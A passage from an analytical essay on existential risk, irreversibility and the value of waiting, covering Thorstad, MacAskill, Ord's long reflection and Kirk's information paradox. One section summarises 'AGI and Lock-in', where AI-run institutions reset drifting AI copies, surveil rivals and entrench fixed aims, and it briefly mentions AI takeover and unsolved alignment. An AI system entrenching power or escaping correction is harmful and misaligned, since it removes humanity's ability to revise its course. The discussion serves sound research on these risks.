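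If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five centuries and a 1 per cent chance of surviving twenty. An option that somebody might use in twenty centuries is then worth about a hundredth of what it would be in a safe world, even if the seal holds and the machinery still works.

Thorstad uses similar arithmetic to argue that people who think the risk is high should often put less value on reducing it, because a later disaster would probably destroy whatever they had saved. He calculates that cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value if the risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century after two dangerous centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

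Much therefore depends on whether the risk will fall soon, and Thorstad finds the arguments for this unconvincing. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he replies that its supporters haven't explained how this would reduce risk so much so quickly. For example, greater unity might make governments care about everybody instead of only their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so unity would make the risk at most twenty times as important to them.

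Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people become richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose in a disaster, so they should spend more of their income on safety. In his economic model, this can eventually push existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries also tend to let others pay for protecting everyone, so they may spend much less than is optimal in the model.

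The third argument is that people will settle other planets, where a disaster on Earth can't reach them. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the natural risks at only one in ten thousand per century, and a few settlers on Mars would give little protection against an engineered disease that someone could carry there.

These objections are persuasive against anyone who expects a steep and early fall, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. A controller may need a much smaller fall in risk than Sagan's followers do. The owners of the vaccine plant could justify a ten-year wait if the danger of an epidemic fell from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent a year, and better border checks might achieve that. Thorstad's argument matters much more to a controller who plans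 to keep something closed for a thousand years.

Efforts to make the world safer may themselves be risky. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) therefore separates state risk from transition risk in studying how technological progress affects survival. Faster progress could reduce state risk by shortening a dangerous period, but increase transition risk by adding new steps that might go wrong.

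### How others can take the option away

Even if no disaster happens, other people can decide the system's future while the controller waits. They might outlaw the system, build a rival to it or gain enough power to decide who uses it. Such decisions have usually been temporary, because laws change and governments fall. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could make some last for millions of years.

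"AGI and Lock-in" defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Its argument has three steps. The first is that an institution could store its aims as an AI that judges new cases, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to stop the copies from degrading.

The second step is about obedience. Human officials have their own desires, and their replacements may have different ones. An institution run by AI systems could test them thoroughly and reset them often. If it suspected that their values had drifted, it could start an original copy and ask for its judgement, or take a majority vote among many copies.

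Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival or moving beyond its reach in space. It could also spread its equipment widely enough to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could then last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of resources.

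Finnveden and colleagues give a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as an example of a goal that AI could preserve. Such a ban could make a provisional seal permanent without any change to the sealed system itself. Later lawmakers can usually get around an ordinary ban because they control the officials who enforce it, but they would not have that control if the officials were all AI systems loyal to the original text. Whether that would be good depends on the text. Finnveden and colleagues note that the same stability could preserve liberal democracy or entrench badly chosen values.

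The argument depends on three large assumptions: that AGI will exist, that people will learn how to give it the aims they intend, and that enough powerful countries will cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem of giving AGI the intended aims is solvable with enough time and effort, but say it hasn't been solved yet. Most importantly, the claim is only about what would be feasible, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't later change. They also accept that institutions free to pursue philosophy might all end up with similar values, in which case only those that restricted inquiry could preserve very different ones.

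In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers how likely today's choices are to have lasting effects. He is answering people who think these effects will fade over long periods, as most have in the past. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a substantial part of civilisation's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse.

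MacAskill replies that a period of constant change can still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He thinks history has changed so much partly because rulers die, can't choose what their successors will value, and face new inventions and foreign rivals. Technology could remove each of these causes. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have ruled indefinitely and filled the army and police with copies of himself. People may also be able to design AI systems, or their own children, to share their values. A single power that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals, and a society that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises.

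He adds an idea he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a long one because each period in power gives rulers the means to secure the next. In an invented example, a regime with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every decade has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance is the same in the first decade but halves in each decade after that, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

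MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That figure is a personal judgement, and the comparison with a roulette wheel gives it little support. A roulette ball stops because friction slows it, so the comparison holds only if the causes of social change are also weakening. AI might remove some of those causes and create others, such as new kinds of beings with aims that nobody planned. Still, a controller has reason to worry about a regime that lasts eighty years rather than a million, because it could outlive everyone who knew how to open the vault.

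### Options in futures that have gone badly

Some people who think about the long-term future apply the case for sealing to humanity. They say that if nobody knows whether the future will be good on balance, civilisation should continue while people find out, because later generations can decide to stop but nobody can undo extinction.

Critics who are most concerned with preventing extreme suffering think that this option fails when it is most needed. In a future bad enough that stopping would be best, the people in charge would probably be cruel, indifferent or unable to cooperate. If they were thoughtful and well organised enough to use the option, they would probably have prevented most of the suffering already. The critics want some of the effort that goes into preserving the future to go into preventing its worst versions. They don't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely.

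The same problem affects a controller that seals a weapon and counts on a later government to destroy it if necessary. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the country has an 80 per cent chance of being well governed. If it is well governed, the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a serious threat, and the government is 90 per cent likely to destroy it in time. If it is badly governed, the chance of a serious threat is 60 per cent, but the government is only 5 per cent likely to act.

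On average, there is a 16 per cent chance of a serious threat and a 73 per cent chance of a government that would act on one. Multiplying the two suggests that the option will prevent a disaster 11.7 per cent of the time. This is wrong, because the threat is greatest under the governments least likely to respond. The correct figure is

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.042,

or 4.2 per cent. The controller would have overestimated the option almost threefold.

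The best reply is that 4.2 per cent is still worth having. Most of it comes from well-governed futures, where things can go wrong even though nobody wants them to. A decent government may discover that a store is leaking or that its predecessors misjudged a risk, and will be glad to have a choice. Later generations may also learn something that changes their view of which outcomes are worst. This reply works for honest mistakes, which are common, but not for a government that wants the weapon for the reason the first controller feared it. A controller mainly worried about such a government should give almost no weight to the option of destroying the weapon later.

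### The long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most ambitious proposal for deliberate waiting. Ord wants humanity first to bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, and then to enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future is best. Humanity would take large, irreversible steps only after that.

The order of these stages resolves the objection about outside danger. At Ord's estimate of a one in six risk, a century of reflection would be extremely dangerous. If people had already reduced the risk to 0.1 per cent a century, a thousand years of reflection would carry about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. That risk would be worth taking if the future could last for millions of years and people now have badly mistaken ideas about what makes it good.

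A harder problem is that everyone has to wait. If one group left to settle distant stars during the reflection, the rest might never be able to call it back, and the distances would make later agreement very difficult. Somebody would need the power to stop such groups throughout the reflection. Whoever held that power would be much like the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which watches its rivals and keeps them from leaving. An institution set up to keep the future open could therefore cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent, especially if it also decided when the reflection was over.

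Critics also doubt that a long reflection would happen or work. Civilisation has usually followed people's immediate interests, and critics see little reason to expect it to wait for philosophers. Even if it did, people might never agree, or a ruthless group might take over and impose its own answer. Some critics conclude that people should do as much of the thinking as possible now, instead of counting on a better opportunity later.

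Ord's supporters could reduce the danger by proposing a treaty that banned only a short list of irreversible acts, such as launching ships to other stars. People would still be free to live, trade and argue as they liked, and enforcing the treaty would take far less power than supervising all of society. The treaty could also expire on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. But a group that wanted to leave could then wait for it to expire, so a weaker ban would do less to serve the reflection's purpose.

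### When better information makes disaster more likely

The long reflection, like the ten-year study of the vaccine plant, assumes that learning more makes a disaster less likely. Free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, but it can hurt several people if they each react to the same news in a way that harms them all. Kirk claims in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) that more precise information can increase the chance of an irreversible collapse in that situation.

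His result holds only if failure is permanent and people's behaviour changes abruptly when their confidence falls below some threshold. In his main example, two investors keep a business going as long as they are confident enough in it, and it fails for good if either withdraws. He also assumes that everyone relies on the same public source of information and can't secretly gather more.

The effect could also arise with sealed systems. Suppose several governments hold stocks of a virus under a ban, and each is 60 per cent confident that the others are complying. If that confidence fell below 50 per cent, they would all start work on weapons, and this work would carry a 30 per cent chance of releasing the virus. An inspection is equally likely to raise their confidence to 80 per cent or lower it to 40 per cent.

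Without the inspection, nobody starts and the risk is zero. With it, there is an even chance of a race, so the risk is 15 per cent. A good result can't offset this, because the governments were already holding back and the risk can't fall below zero.

The effect of an inspection depends on where the governments start. If they had begun at 40 per cent confidence, they would already be racing, with a 30 per cent risk. An inspection equally likely to move their confidence to 60 or 20 per cent would then halve the risk. In this example, information does harm only if the governments are on the safe side of the threshold and the news could push them over it.

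Kirk goes much further, claiming that greater precision increases the chance of collapse over every finite period and that some secrecy is necessary for survival. His proofs don't support this. One step assumes that a curve bends downwards at the threshold, but the curve gets steeper there, so it bends upwards. In the investors' example, he says that the chance of a mistaken withdrawal from a sound business approaches certainty as the information becomes perfect, but by his own formula it approaches zero.

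The narrower effect is real but is a weak argument for secrecy. The example counts only the danger from the governments' reactions. If one of them is cheating, cancelling the inspection leaves the others calm and unprepared. Secrecy would also keep the results from a successor who might need them to decide what to do with the stocks. The governments would do better to agree before the inspection on what each will do if it goes badly, such as moving its stocks to a site that none of them can enter alone.
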